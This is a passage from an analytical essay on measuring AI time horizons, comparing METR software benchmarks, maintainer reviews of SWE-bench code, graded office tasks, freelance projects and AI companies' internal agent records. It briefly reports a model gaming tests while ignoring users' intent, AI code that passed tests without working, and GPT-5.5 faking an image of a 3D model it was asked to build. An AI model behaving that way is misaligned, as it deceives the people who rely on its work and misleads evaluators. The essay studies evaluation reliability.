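The models were also slow to look for information. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file explaining how to use a programming interface. The models typically guessed at the commands first and opened the file only after an error. In another task, they had to read a file in an unknown text encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and the researchers never saw a model run the standard command for identifying a file's encoding.

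Guessing first does little harm when an error message appears within a second. It would do much more harm if the first wrong guess deleted a customer's data or if nobody noticed the error for a month. These transcripts come from models released by early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

### The same code, graded twice

Comparing different tasks always leaves room for other explanations. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) avoided this by grading the same code in two ways. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Automatic tests checked whether the code worked, and METR's staff reviewed it themselves.

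The agent's code often did what the task required but was not easily usable as it stood. Reviewers objected to missing tests, violations of the project's formatting rules and generally poor code quality. These faults do not make a program give the wrong output, so automatic tests tend to miss them.

The study covered only 18 tasks and one model, so its rejection rate is imprecise. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, which may have made them stricter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a reputation for getting tests to pass while ignoring what the user wanted, so other models might have done better.

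Human grading can also be inconsistent. When Kwa and colleagues had people score solutions to issues from METR's own repository, different maintainers' scores correlated at about 0.9, but contractors' scores correlated at only 0.5–0.6. Maintainers also took 3.5 minutes per solution, while contractors took eight. Even at the maintainers' speed, reviewing six attempts at each of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite would take about 80 hours per model, and solutions to the longest tasks would need much longer reviews. Automatic tests are reusable and run quickly, so METR has good practical reasons to rely on them.

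### Maintainers review SWE-bench solutions

In March, METR (2026) published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of issues from public software projects. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed proposed changes to their projects. The study covered changes by five AI models and 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes for the same issues, which the projects had accepted at the time. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one, meaning accept it into the project's main code, and gave a reason if they wouldn't.

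The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them were already part of the projects. Many of these rejections were over small matters, since the maintainers judged the average human change to be 90% of the way to being acceptable. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A model with a merge rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

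On average, the models' changes passed the tests on 56% of issues. Maintainers would have merged the changes on about 21% of issues, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this by saying that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The adjusted gap of 24 percentage points has a standard error of under three points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

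Some of the rejected changes were messy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue at all, despite passing the tests. The mix varied between models:

| Model | Issues on which it passed the tests, out of 95 | What the maintainers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Lowest starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable changes than 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without working properly |
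| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more acceptable changes than 3.7 Sonnet, but more whose only fault was poor code quality |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much poorer code quality than the Claude models |

Tests and maintainer reviews show progress at different points. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the model passed the tests on nine more issues, but the share of changes that maintainers would merge barely changed. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the model passed the tests on only three more issues, but the code became noticeably better.

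The review favored the AI systems in that maintainers ignored missing tests, one of the main complaints in the 2025 study. But it also put the systems at a disadvantage by giving them only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code.

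The tests rarely rejected good code. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid changes for only one issue.

### Did approval rise more slowly than test scores?

Maintainers' approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If we count only models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On Sphinx, approval rose 21 points a year more slowly than test scores, while on scikit-learn it appeared to rise 12 points a year faster.

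Even if the difference is real, it wouldn't show that newer models are worse at turning working code into acceptable code. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, the test pass rate rose by about 35 percentage points in 15 months, or 27 points a year. If maintainers had always accepted the same 56% of passing changes, approval would have risen by about 15 points a year. That is 12 points less than the pass rate did, which is close to the measured gap of 9.6 points.

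### From rejected code to shorter horizons

A constant acceptance rate can still shorten time horizons a great deal. Suppose maintainers accept 75% of the work that passes the tests, whatever its length. For half of an AI system's attempts to end in acceptable work, it must pass the tests on 67% of them, because 75% of 67% is 50%. It can do that only on shorter tasks. With a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, the horizon falls by a factor of 2.2:

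| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | Test pass rate needed for 50% acceptable work | Reduction in the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 1.3 times |
| 75% | 67% | 2.2 times |
| 56% | 89% | about 12 times |
| 50% | 100% | no 50% horizon at any length |

The third row uses the adjusted average from the maintainers' study, which would reduce a 40-hour horizon to about three and a half hours. The last row assumes that reviewers reject half of all passing work, so even a system that passes every test would produce acceptable work only half the time.

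These figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates of real horizons, because nobody knows whether the acceptance rate stays the same as tasks get longer. SWE-bench issues are small, with human changes averaging about 17 lines of code. The tasks in the 2025 study needed over 500 lines, which gives reviewers far more to object to.

A stricter standard also makes a task longer for people. A contractor who needs two hours to write code that passes the tests may need three if she must also write documentation, follow the project's style and answer a reviewer's comments. The AI system then faces a three-hour task, and its horizon will look too short if its lower success rate is still matched to the two-hour label. For a fair measurement, researchers would time people until their work met the stricter standard, and would let the AI system revise its work in response to the same comments.

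### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included work that calls for judgment and that a program can't easily grade. Models did worse on this work than on coding. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful.

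A flaw in an evaluation may become apparent only after someone has built the evaluation and run it on several models. An AI system that relies on quick feedback to correct itself therefore gets little feedback while building one.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The best models have a software horizon of roughly a working week, and scoring an argument probably takes a person much less time than that. If so, human time is a poor guide to how hard this task is for AI, as it was for some of the visual puzzles.

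Neither result gives a horizon. If no model designs a useful evaluation, the 50% horizon for such work must be shorter than the time this task takes people, but it could be slightly shorter or a hundred times shorter. Such a result also can't show whether newer models are improving, because a model that comes close to a useful design fails just as one that produces nonsense does. Partial scores or easier versions of the task would be more informative.

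Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

### Whether the order of systems survives

Messiness could shorten every horizon without making the scale useless for ranking AI systems. In the standard formula, the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). If messiness lowers a system's log-odds of success by m at every task length, the horizon becomes:

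2^((a − m)/b) = original horizon × 2^(−m/b)

All horizons shrink by the same factor only if m/b is the same for every system. The two invented systems from the first section both have a slope of 0.6, and their horizons are 128 and 256 minutes. If messiness lowers both systems' log-odds of success by 0.6, their horizons fall to 64 and 128 minutes, and the second is still twice the first. If it lowers the second system's log-odds by 1.8 instead, that system's horizon falls to 32 minutes, below the first system's 64.

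Two systems that are equally bad at handling messiness can also lose different proportions of their horizons if their slopes differ. A loss of 0.6 halves the horizon of a system with a slope of 0.6, but shortens it by only about a third if the slope is 1.

The limited evidence suggests that newer models still outperform older ones on messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that success rose at similar rates on tidier and messier tasks. If messiness had hurt newer models much more than older ones, success should have risen more slowly on the messier tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also clearly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the maintainers reviewed their work.

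For models released at about the same time, the evidence points the other way. GPT-5 passed the tests on one more issue than Claude Opus 4, but its code quality was much poorer. A difference of one issue in 95 is too small to rank the two models, and a modest difference in acceptance rates is enough to reverse their order. If maintainers accept 75% of one system's passing work and 60% of another's, and both have a slope of 0.6, the first system's horizon falls by a factor of 2.2 and the second's by a factor of 6.4. The second system would need a test-based horizon nearly three times as long as the first's to match it after maintainer review.

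The recent speed-up in AI progress may also not extend to messier work. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. Progress on WeirdML, where models work without external tools, didn't speed up in the same way, though Epoch had too little data from before reasoning models to rule out a change. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

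If messiness reduces horizons by a constant factor, horizons on messy tasks grow as fast as those on tidy tasks but lag by a fixed amount of time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fourfold reduction puts messy work about seven months behind tidy work. That is a reasonable way to think about somewhat messier software tasks. We can't calculate a delay for designing evaluations or judging arguments, because no one has measured a growth rate for them.

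## Tasks from ordinary occupations, graded by people

Human time strongly predicts which of METR's software tasks an AI system will fail, but it predicts very little for written tasks from ordinary American jobs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes an MIT FutureTech study in which experienced workers graded more than 60,000 AI answers. Success fell by only six or seven percentage points when a task took people ten times as long. We can still calculate a 50% horizon from such a shallow curve, but the result is close to meaningless.

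### How the study worked

The researchers started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer.

In one five-minute task, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter has to write out three bills for one table, with different taxes on food and alcohol. Planning a tutoring session for a struggling student takes half an hour, and preparing a project status presentation takes four hours. Designing a nine-month program to train future supervisors takes a week.

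For each example, five of 41 language models wrote an answer of no more than 700 words. The newest of these models came out in August 2025. The graders had at least six months' experience in the occupation, and the researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. The graders scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it. A score of 7 means the answer is good enough to use without edits, 8 that it matches an average worker's, and 9 that it is better. They also estimated how long the task would take a person, nearly always after reading the answers.

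The researchers replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times and other signs of careless work. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations. The first version, from April, had a little over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations.

### A nearly flat curve

Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers were good enough to use without edits, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The table shows the success rates that the fitted curves give for each task length. For comparison, the last column shows an invented system that also passes 59% of four-hour tasks but has a slope of 0.6, the average on METR's suite.

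| Human time | Good enough to use | At least average | Better than average | Invented system with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 60% | 34% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 55% | 30% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 59% | 49% | 27% | 59% |
| 24 hours | 54% | 44% | 23% | 24% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% | 17% |

Under the "good enough" standard, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time, or about 0.08 for each doubling. The fall per doubling is well below METR's cut-off of 0.25 for benchmarks in other domains.

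The study's title refers to two possible effects of model improvement. If the curve is steep, an improvement takes a narrow band of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success, and the people who do those tasks get little warning (a crashing wave). If the curve is shallow, success rates rise a little on all tasks (a rising tide). Models from 2025 did better than those from 2023–2024 by about the same amount at every task length.

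The curve is shallow within fields as well. In 11 of 22 groups of occupations, success fell measurably with task length, with slopes between 0.14 and 0.39 per tenfold increase. In the other 11, the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. Average success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, so the field mattered about as much as whether the task took five minutes or a week.

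These percentages don't measure how much work firms could hand over to AI. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* reports Mertens's own warning that the models received all the relevant information in the prompt, which an employer might find expensive or legally difficult to supply.

### How two percentage points double a horizon

The fitted curve reaches 50% at about 100 hours. If a slightly better set of models passed 52% of 100-hour tasks and the slope stayed the same, the log-odds of success would be 0.08 higher. Doubling the task length lowers the log-odds by the same amount, so the new horizon would be about 200 hours. With METR's slope, the same two-point gain would lengthen the horizon by only 10%.

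| Success at the old horizon | Growth in horizon, METR's average slope | Growth in horizon, Mertens and colleagues' slope |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 55% | 1.3 times | 5.5 times |
| 60% | 1.6 times | 32 times |

The grading standard has an equally large effect, even with the same models and answers. Requiring average quality instead of "good enough" lowers overall success by ten percentage points and cuts the horizon from 100 hours to about two and a half. If the work must be better than average, success is below 50% even on one-minute tasks, so there is no usable horizon.

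The estimated horizon also changed greatly between the two versions of the study. In April, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the best models of spring 2024 had a 50% horizon of three to four hours. The coefficients in the July version imply a horizon of about 30 hours, although the estimated success rate on tasks of three to four hours rose only from 50% to about 57%.

The doubling time is just as fragile. In the July version, the best models gained 0.411 in log-odds per year, and their slope was 0.308 per tenfold increase in task length. A doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold increase, so:

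doubling time = 0.301 × 0.308 / 0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months

That is faster than the 3.6 months METR reported in November 2026. But with METR's average slope of about 2 per tenfold increase in task length, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of about a year and a half. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 amounts to a yearly gain of about 1.7 in log-odds. In log-odds, AI therefore improved roughly four times as fast on METR's tasks as on the office tasks, even though the office tasks had the shorter doubling time.

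The doubling time was 3.8 months in the April version and shorter in July, even though the estimated yearly gain in success barely changed, at 8–11 percentage points in April and 7.9–10 in July. Mertens and colleagues recognize the problem and prefer to report success rates. On tasks that take an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in summer 2025. Over the same period, the length of task at which they succeed 60% of the time (the 60% horizon) rose from an hour and a half to about 70 hours.

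They also project success rates of 88–97% on most of these tasks by 2030. In April, they had projected 80–95% by 2029. They regard the new projection as an upper limit because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace.

### Why METR's curve is steeper

When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data, they got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task time, four times the slope from their own data. METR's average slope of about 2 comes from fitting each model separately, and pooling weak and strong models probably flattens the curve. Several differences between the studies might explain the fourfold gap.

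The range of task lengths isn't the main reason the slopes differ. The O\*NET data have almost no very short tasks, but leaving out METR's shortest tasks only reduced its slope from 1.08 to 0.99. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data doesn't explain the difference either, because it ends at 30 minutes and 90% of the O\*NET tasks take at least that long.

Pooling 41 models of different ability could also have flattened the O\*NET curve. The researchers checked this by fitting each model separately, and with few exceptions the individual curves were no steeper.

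Errors in the time estimates are harder to dismiss. Each estimate comes from one person who read a short description of the task but didn't do it. If many tasks estimated at ten hours really take two, and vice versa, success will seem to depend less on length than it does. Mertens and colleagues simulated such errors and found that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. They consider errors that large implausible.

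That test is probably too strict. The simulation treated the workers' estimates as correct and added errors to them, but the spread of the estimates already includes error. The middle 80% of the estimates run from half an hour to 25 hours, a factor of 50. METR thinks that four out of five of its own researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of the truth in either direction, so the middle 80% of those errors span a factor of 16. If the workers' guesses are about as good, error accounts for (log 16 / log 50)², or about half, of the variation in their estimates. The true slope would then be 0.54, about twice the measured one but still only half the slope in METR's pooled data, so errors of this size would explain only part of the gap.

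Lenient grading could also make the decline in success on longer tasks look smaller than it is. Suppose an AI's true success rate falls from 60% on short tasks to 20% on long ones, and graders approve half of the bad answers. The measured rate then falls only from 80% to 60%. The effect is stronger if graders overlook more flaws in long tasks, which seems likely. They can easily check the arithmetic on a restaurant bill, but they can't tell from 700 words whether a training program will produce good supervisors.

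Raising the pass mark from average to better-than-average quality didn't make the curve steeper; the slope went from 0.26 to 0.21. This shows that the result doesn't depend on where the pass mark is, but it can't show whether graders noticed the flaws. People aren't always lenient. For example, software maintainers turned down about half of the AI code that passed its tests.

The most convincing explanation is that the two sets of tasks involve different forms of work. A METR agent has to complete many steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. The O\*NET models wrote a single short answer without opening a file, using a program or asking a question. Designing a training program takes a person a week largely because of the reading, meetings and redrafting, none of which the models do. Their answers to one-week tasks are about as long as their answers to four-hour tasks.

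Mertens and colleagues formalize this idea. If success requires completing a chain of dependent steps, the slope reflects how quickly the chain grows as tasks get longer. The slope would be shallow if a week-long writing task had hardly more dependent steps than a short one. The slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, close to the average for all jobs, which fits this explanation. The subject matter of METR's tasks is therefore unlikely to explain its steep curve.

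### Finished work from 44 occupations

GDPval, a test from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses tasks that are closer to complete pieces of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the 1,320 tasks, based on their own work, such as spreadsheets, slide decks, design files and reports. The tasks cover 44 occupations and take an expert about seven hours on average. About two thirds come with files that the AI has to use.

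For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with the professional's without knowing which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

On these tasks, human completion time did predict AI success. AI did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and its win rate declined steadily as tasks got longer. This fits the idea that length matters more when the AI has to produce a complete piece of work.

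However, the AI's win rate against professionals could fall on longer tasks even if its own work were equally good at every length, because someone who spent 30 hours on a report has probably produced something more polished than someone who spent one. The graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

In GDPval, the AI gets full instructions and a single attempt. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out where to find data and how to approach the problem.

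### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for paying clients. They include 3D models, architectural plans, animated videos, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides.

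In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. By July 2026, when the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered an update, the best result was about 16%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the early improvement came from better equipment. For the July update, agents had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticized their drafts.

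The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that these results don't support a time horizon. Success was flat or rose slightly as human hours increased. The models couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

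Claude Fable 5, the best model in that analysis, passed 15.8% of projects, or about 38. With so few successes, a slope as shallow as the one in the O\*NET study would be hard to distinguish from a flat line, though one as steep as METR's would have been obvious. Fable 5.2 passes far more projects, so its results would allow a better test.

The single-answer explanation doesn't apply here, because the agents had to carry out entire projects. The times are also better than those in the O\*NET study, since they come from the people who did the work. A more likely reason is the mix of projects, since the type of work, such as video or code, may matter enough to hide any effect of length. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI within fields such as coding.

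The horizon formula gives absurd results when the success rate rises with task length. Suppose an AI passes 15% of one-hour projects and 20% of 100-hour projects. Extending that curve to 50% gives a horizon of about a million years. If the AI then improves by 0.5 in log-odds at every length, its horizon falls to about 1,400 years.

Software horizons are also a poor guide to how many of these projects a model passes. GPT-6 Astra has a software horizon of about 40 hours. With METR's average slope, it should pass about 75% of tasks that take 11.5 hours, the median project length, but it passed about 21% of the projects.

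The pass rate also depends on whether people or an AI judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with people's grades on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did.

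### Price as a substitute for hours

Measuring how many hours a job takes is expensive, but the job's price may not be a good replacement. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, better-paid jobs were not measurably harder for OpenAI's o1. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes SWE-Lancer as more than 1,400 real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total.

This may be because hours don't predict success on these jobs, or because price doesn't track hours. The second explanation seems more likely for software, where measured hours predict AI success well on METR's suite. A $500 job could take a specialist four hours at $125 an hour or a beginner 20 hours at $25. Clients also pay more for urgent work, and they often agree on a price before anyone knows how long the job will take.

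Hourly rates differ between markets as well. Projects in the Remote Labor Index paid about $22 per hour of work on average, while METR paid its contractors $50 to $100 an hour. $500 therefore buys about 23 hours of work at the Remote Labor Index average and five to ten hours at METR's rates.

The other two tests of paid work can't settle whether price or time is at fault on SWE-Lancer. GDPval calculates each task's value by multiplying its hours by the occupation's median wage, so the prices add no information about difficulty beyond the hours. On the Remote Labor Index, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money. This doesn't show that expensive projects are harder, because a few very expensive projects raise the average price, and the six or so projects that Manus completed paid about $290 each, more than the median of $200. Settling the question would require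 timing engineers on the SWE-Lancer jobs.

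## Evidence from AI in use

Freelance and office tests are closer to paid work than METR's software suite, but researchers still picked the tasks. AI companies also record the jobs their own staff give to AI. In the most detailed published records, from OpenAI, agents finish fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although the best models have a time horizon of about 40 hours on software tasks.

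### How OpenAI counts successes

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI describes using an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded in sessions where researchers used coding agents. It groups the tasks by how long a person would need, which it treats as a measure of difficulty, as METR does. It leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If a fifth of sessions were uncertain, a measured success rate of 46% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 37% to 57%.

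The September figures counted a task as a success even if a researcher intervened. Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives estimates for tasks that agents completed unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that these estimates come from an updated method, so we can't combine the two sets of figures into one trend.

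The last column below shows what METR's formula would predict for a system with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6:

| Human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 | Prediction from a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 91% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 84% |

Agents did worse on the longer tasks in both months. In October, the log-odds of success fell by about 0.46 for each doubling of human time, compared with 0.6 on METR's suite and only 0.08 on the written office tasks. That supports using human time as a measure of difficulty. But if the time estimates took account of how the session went, tasks that agents struggled with could have been judged longer than they were, which alone would produce some of the decline.

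The type of work mattered at least as much. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. With METR's average slope, that gap corresponds to a 16-fold increase in human time, for example from 20 minutes to more than five hours.

We can get rough horizons from the table by treating each band as a single length, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones. The 50% horizon then rises from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes.

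The 80% figure is very sensitive to small changes in the results, because it comes from extending the curve far below the task lengths in the table. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be much longer, at 28 minutes, even though the agents had done worse.

### Google's and Anthropic's figures

Google has also published data on its own use of AI alongside its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam's comparison, described below, implies that Google's agents have an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. Google concludes in the model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that AI has not significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end. AI has automated some parts of the work, but people remain involved.

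Anthropic measures the share of work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so a ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

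That 26% is not enough to work out a horizon or a success rate. Claude might lead most of the short tasks and few of the long ones, or about a quarter of the tasks at every length. The share also depends on how often staff give Claude a broad prompt.

### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

Naam argues from these records that the influential forecasts are badly wrong. He estimates that benchmark-based 80% horizons for the models in use at each company are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, gives horizons 111 and 114 times as long as those internal ones.

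Naam estimates a model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). He then divides that horizon by the task length at which the company's agents succeed 80% of the time.

The first step can use Epoch AI's rule of thumb that the horizon doubles for every 5 ECI points. Suppose METR has measured an 80% horizon of 90 minutes for one model, and a newer model scores 10 points higher. The newer model's estimated horizon is four times as long, or six hours. If its agents reach 80% success at work only on 12-minute tasks, the ratio of the estimated horizon to the one observed at work is 30.

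Naam's real figures are close to these. He also estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The companies' own 80% horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If he used the same company figures for the smaller ratios, the benchmark-based horizons are about six and a half hours for OpenAI's models and a little over six hours for Google's.

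The 12 minutes for OpenAI is close to the 16 minutes we get from the two October bands. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts or METR's trend suggested. The bands also show slow growth at 80%, but their 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, so the choice of threshold accounts for much of the apparent stagnation.

### Is the conversion at fault?

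An error in converting ECI scores to hours is unlikely to be large enough to explain a 33-fold gap. Critics of the comparison told Naam that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. It was never meant to produce a figure in hours, and an error of 5 points would double or halve the result. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

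METR's November update is a more direct check. The best models had 50% horizons of about 40 hours. 80% horizons are typically a fifth or a sixth as long, so theirs would be roughly seven or eight hours. Naam's estimates of six to six and a half hours for the companies' models therefore look reasonable, but his 26.7 hours for the best models looks several times too long, and the ratios of 133 and 177 deserve much less weight.

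Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. This could explain why OpenAI's records fall short of a horizon estimated for the best model from any company, but it can't explain a gap between those records and the horizons of OpenAI's own models.

### Impossible tasks and insiders' hours

METR tries to make sure that its tasks can be done, but nobody checks this for the tasks that researchers give agents in their own work. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. A person would fail at these tasks too, but in the company's records they count as the agent's failures.

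Impossible tasks shorten horizons in the same way as reviewers' rejections do, but the effect is much larger at 80% than at 50%. If 10% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, the horizons shrink as follows:

| Share of impossible tasks | Reduction in 80% horizon | Reduction in 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
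| 10% | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 15% | 5 times | 1.5 times |
| 19% | 32 times | 1.7 times |
| 20% | no 80% horizon at any length | 1.8 times |

If 19% of the tasks were impossible, that alone would account for almost all of Naam's 33-fold gap. But it would reduce the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.7, and OpenAI's bands give a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra. That share of impossible tasks therefore can't explain why agents fail more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours.

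The two sets of hours may also be based on different kinds of people. METR times contractors who are new to the code. OpenAI's September report defines a task's length only as the estimated time a human would take. For a task inside OpenAI, that human would most naturally be a researcher who already knows the project. Contractors took roughly 5.5 to 19 times as long as maintainers on the same issues in METR's own repository.

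If that range applied at OpenAI, a 12-minute task there would take one of METR's contractors about one to four hours. The gap at 80% would then fall from 33-fold to between less than twofold and sixfold. The range comes from only four small pieces of work, so it can't be used as a correction, but it means the records and METR's chart could both be accurate while differing by a large factor.

Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks. That must be part of the explanation, since software maintainers' rejections alone could shorten a 50% horizon about 12-fold if they were equally common at every task length. Whatever the mix of causes, Naam is right that a manager at OpenAI who expected agents to finish 80% of seven-hour jobs would be badly disappointed. But the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

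### People choose what to delegate

METR gives every system the same tasks, while researchers at OpenAI choose which of their tasks to give an agent. OpenAI cautions that these choices may have changed between March and October, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't by itself show that the agents improved.

A change in the mix of work could raise the success rate considerably. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Such a shift is plausible, because OpenAI found that the use of agents to monitor runs increased notably between January and August.

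Researchers' choice of tasks can also hide progress. As agents become more reliable, people give them harder and vaguer jobs, and OpenAI reports that its staff increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by human time removes only part of this effect, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Tidying up a script and finding out why a model stopped learning can each take a person three hours, and researchers may have moved from delegating the first to delegating the second.

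Records of use are a poor way to rank AI systems. OpenAI's 80% horizon is about a third longer than Google's on Naam's figures, but the companies' staff may delegate different work, and their classifiers may use different standards for success. A company could compare two systems fairly by randomly assigning one of them to each task that a researcher delegates. The result would still apply only to tasks that people chose to delegate.

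Work that nobody delegates doesn't appear in the records. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, so the data can't show how well agents would plan. The Rundown AI reports that researchers criticized the agents' research judgment in interviews and complained of "AI slop". If that is why they do the planning themselves, the agents' overall success rate is higher than it would be on a random sample of the researchers' work.

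The records are a good measure of how often agents currently finish the work that one company gives them, including work that no program could grade. Their most useful result for a scale based on human time is that agents succeeded less often on longer tasks in both months. The level and growth of the horizons are much harder to interpret.

### Do longer horizons save time?

An employer may care less about which tasks an AI can finish alone than about how much it speeds up the work. In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If they consider that an even trade, they believe that six people with agents do as much as ten without, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

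Use has also grown strikingly. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. These figures don't measure how much useful work the agents did, since an agent may run all night without producing any.

METR has measured time savings with randomized trials. In the first, 16 developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces of an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. The data come from February to June 2025, when the best models had horizons of about one to two hours.

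Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2025) worried that people would conclude from this that AI tools were not useful in general, since it had recently reported that AI could complete tasks that take humans one to two hours.

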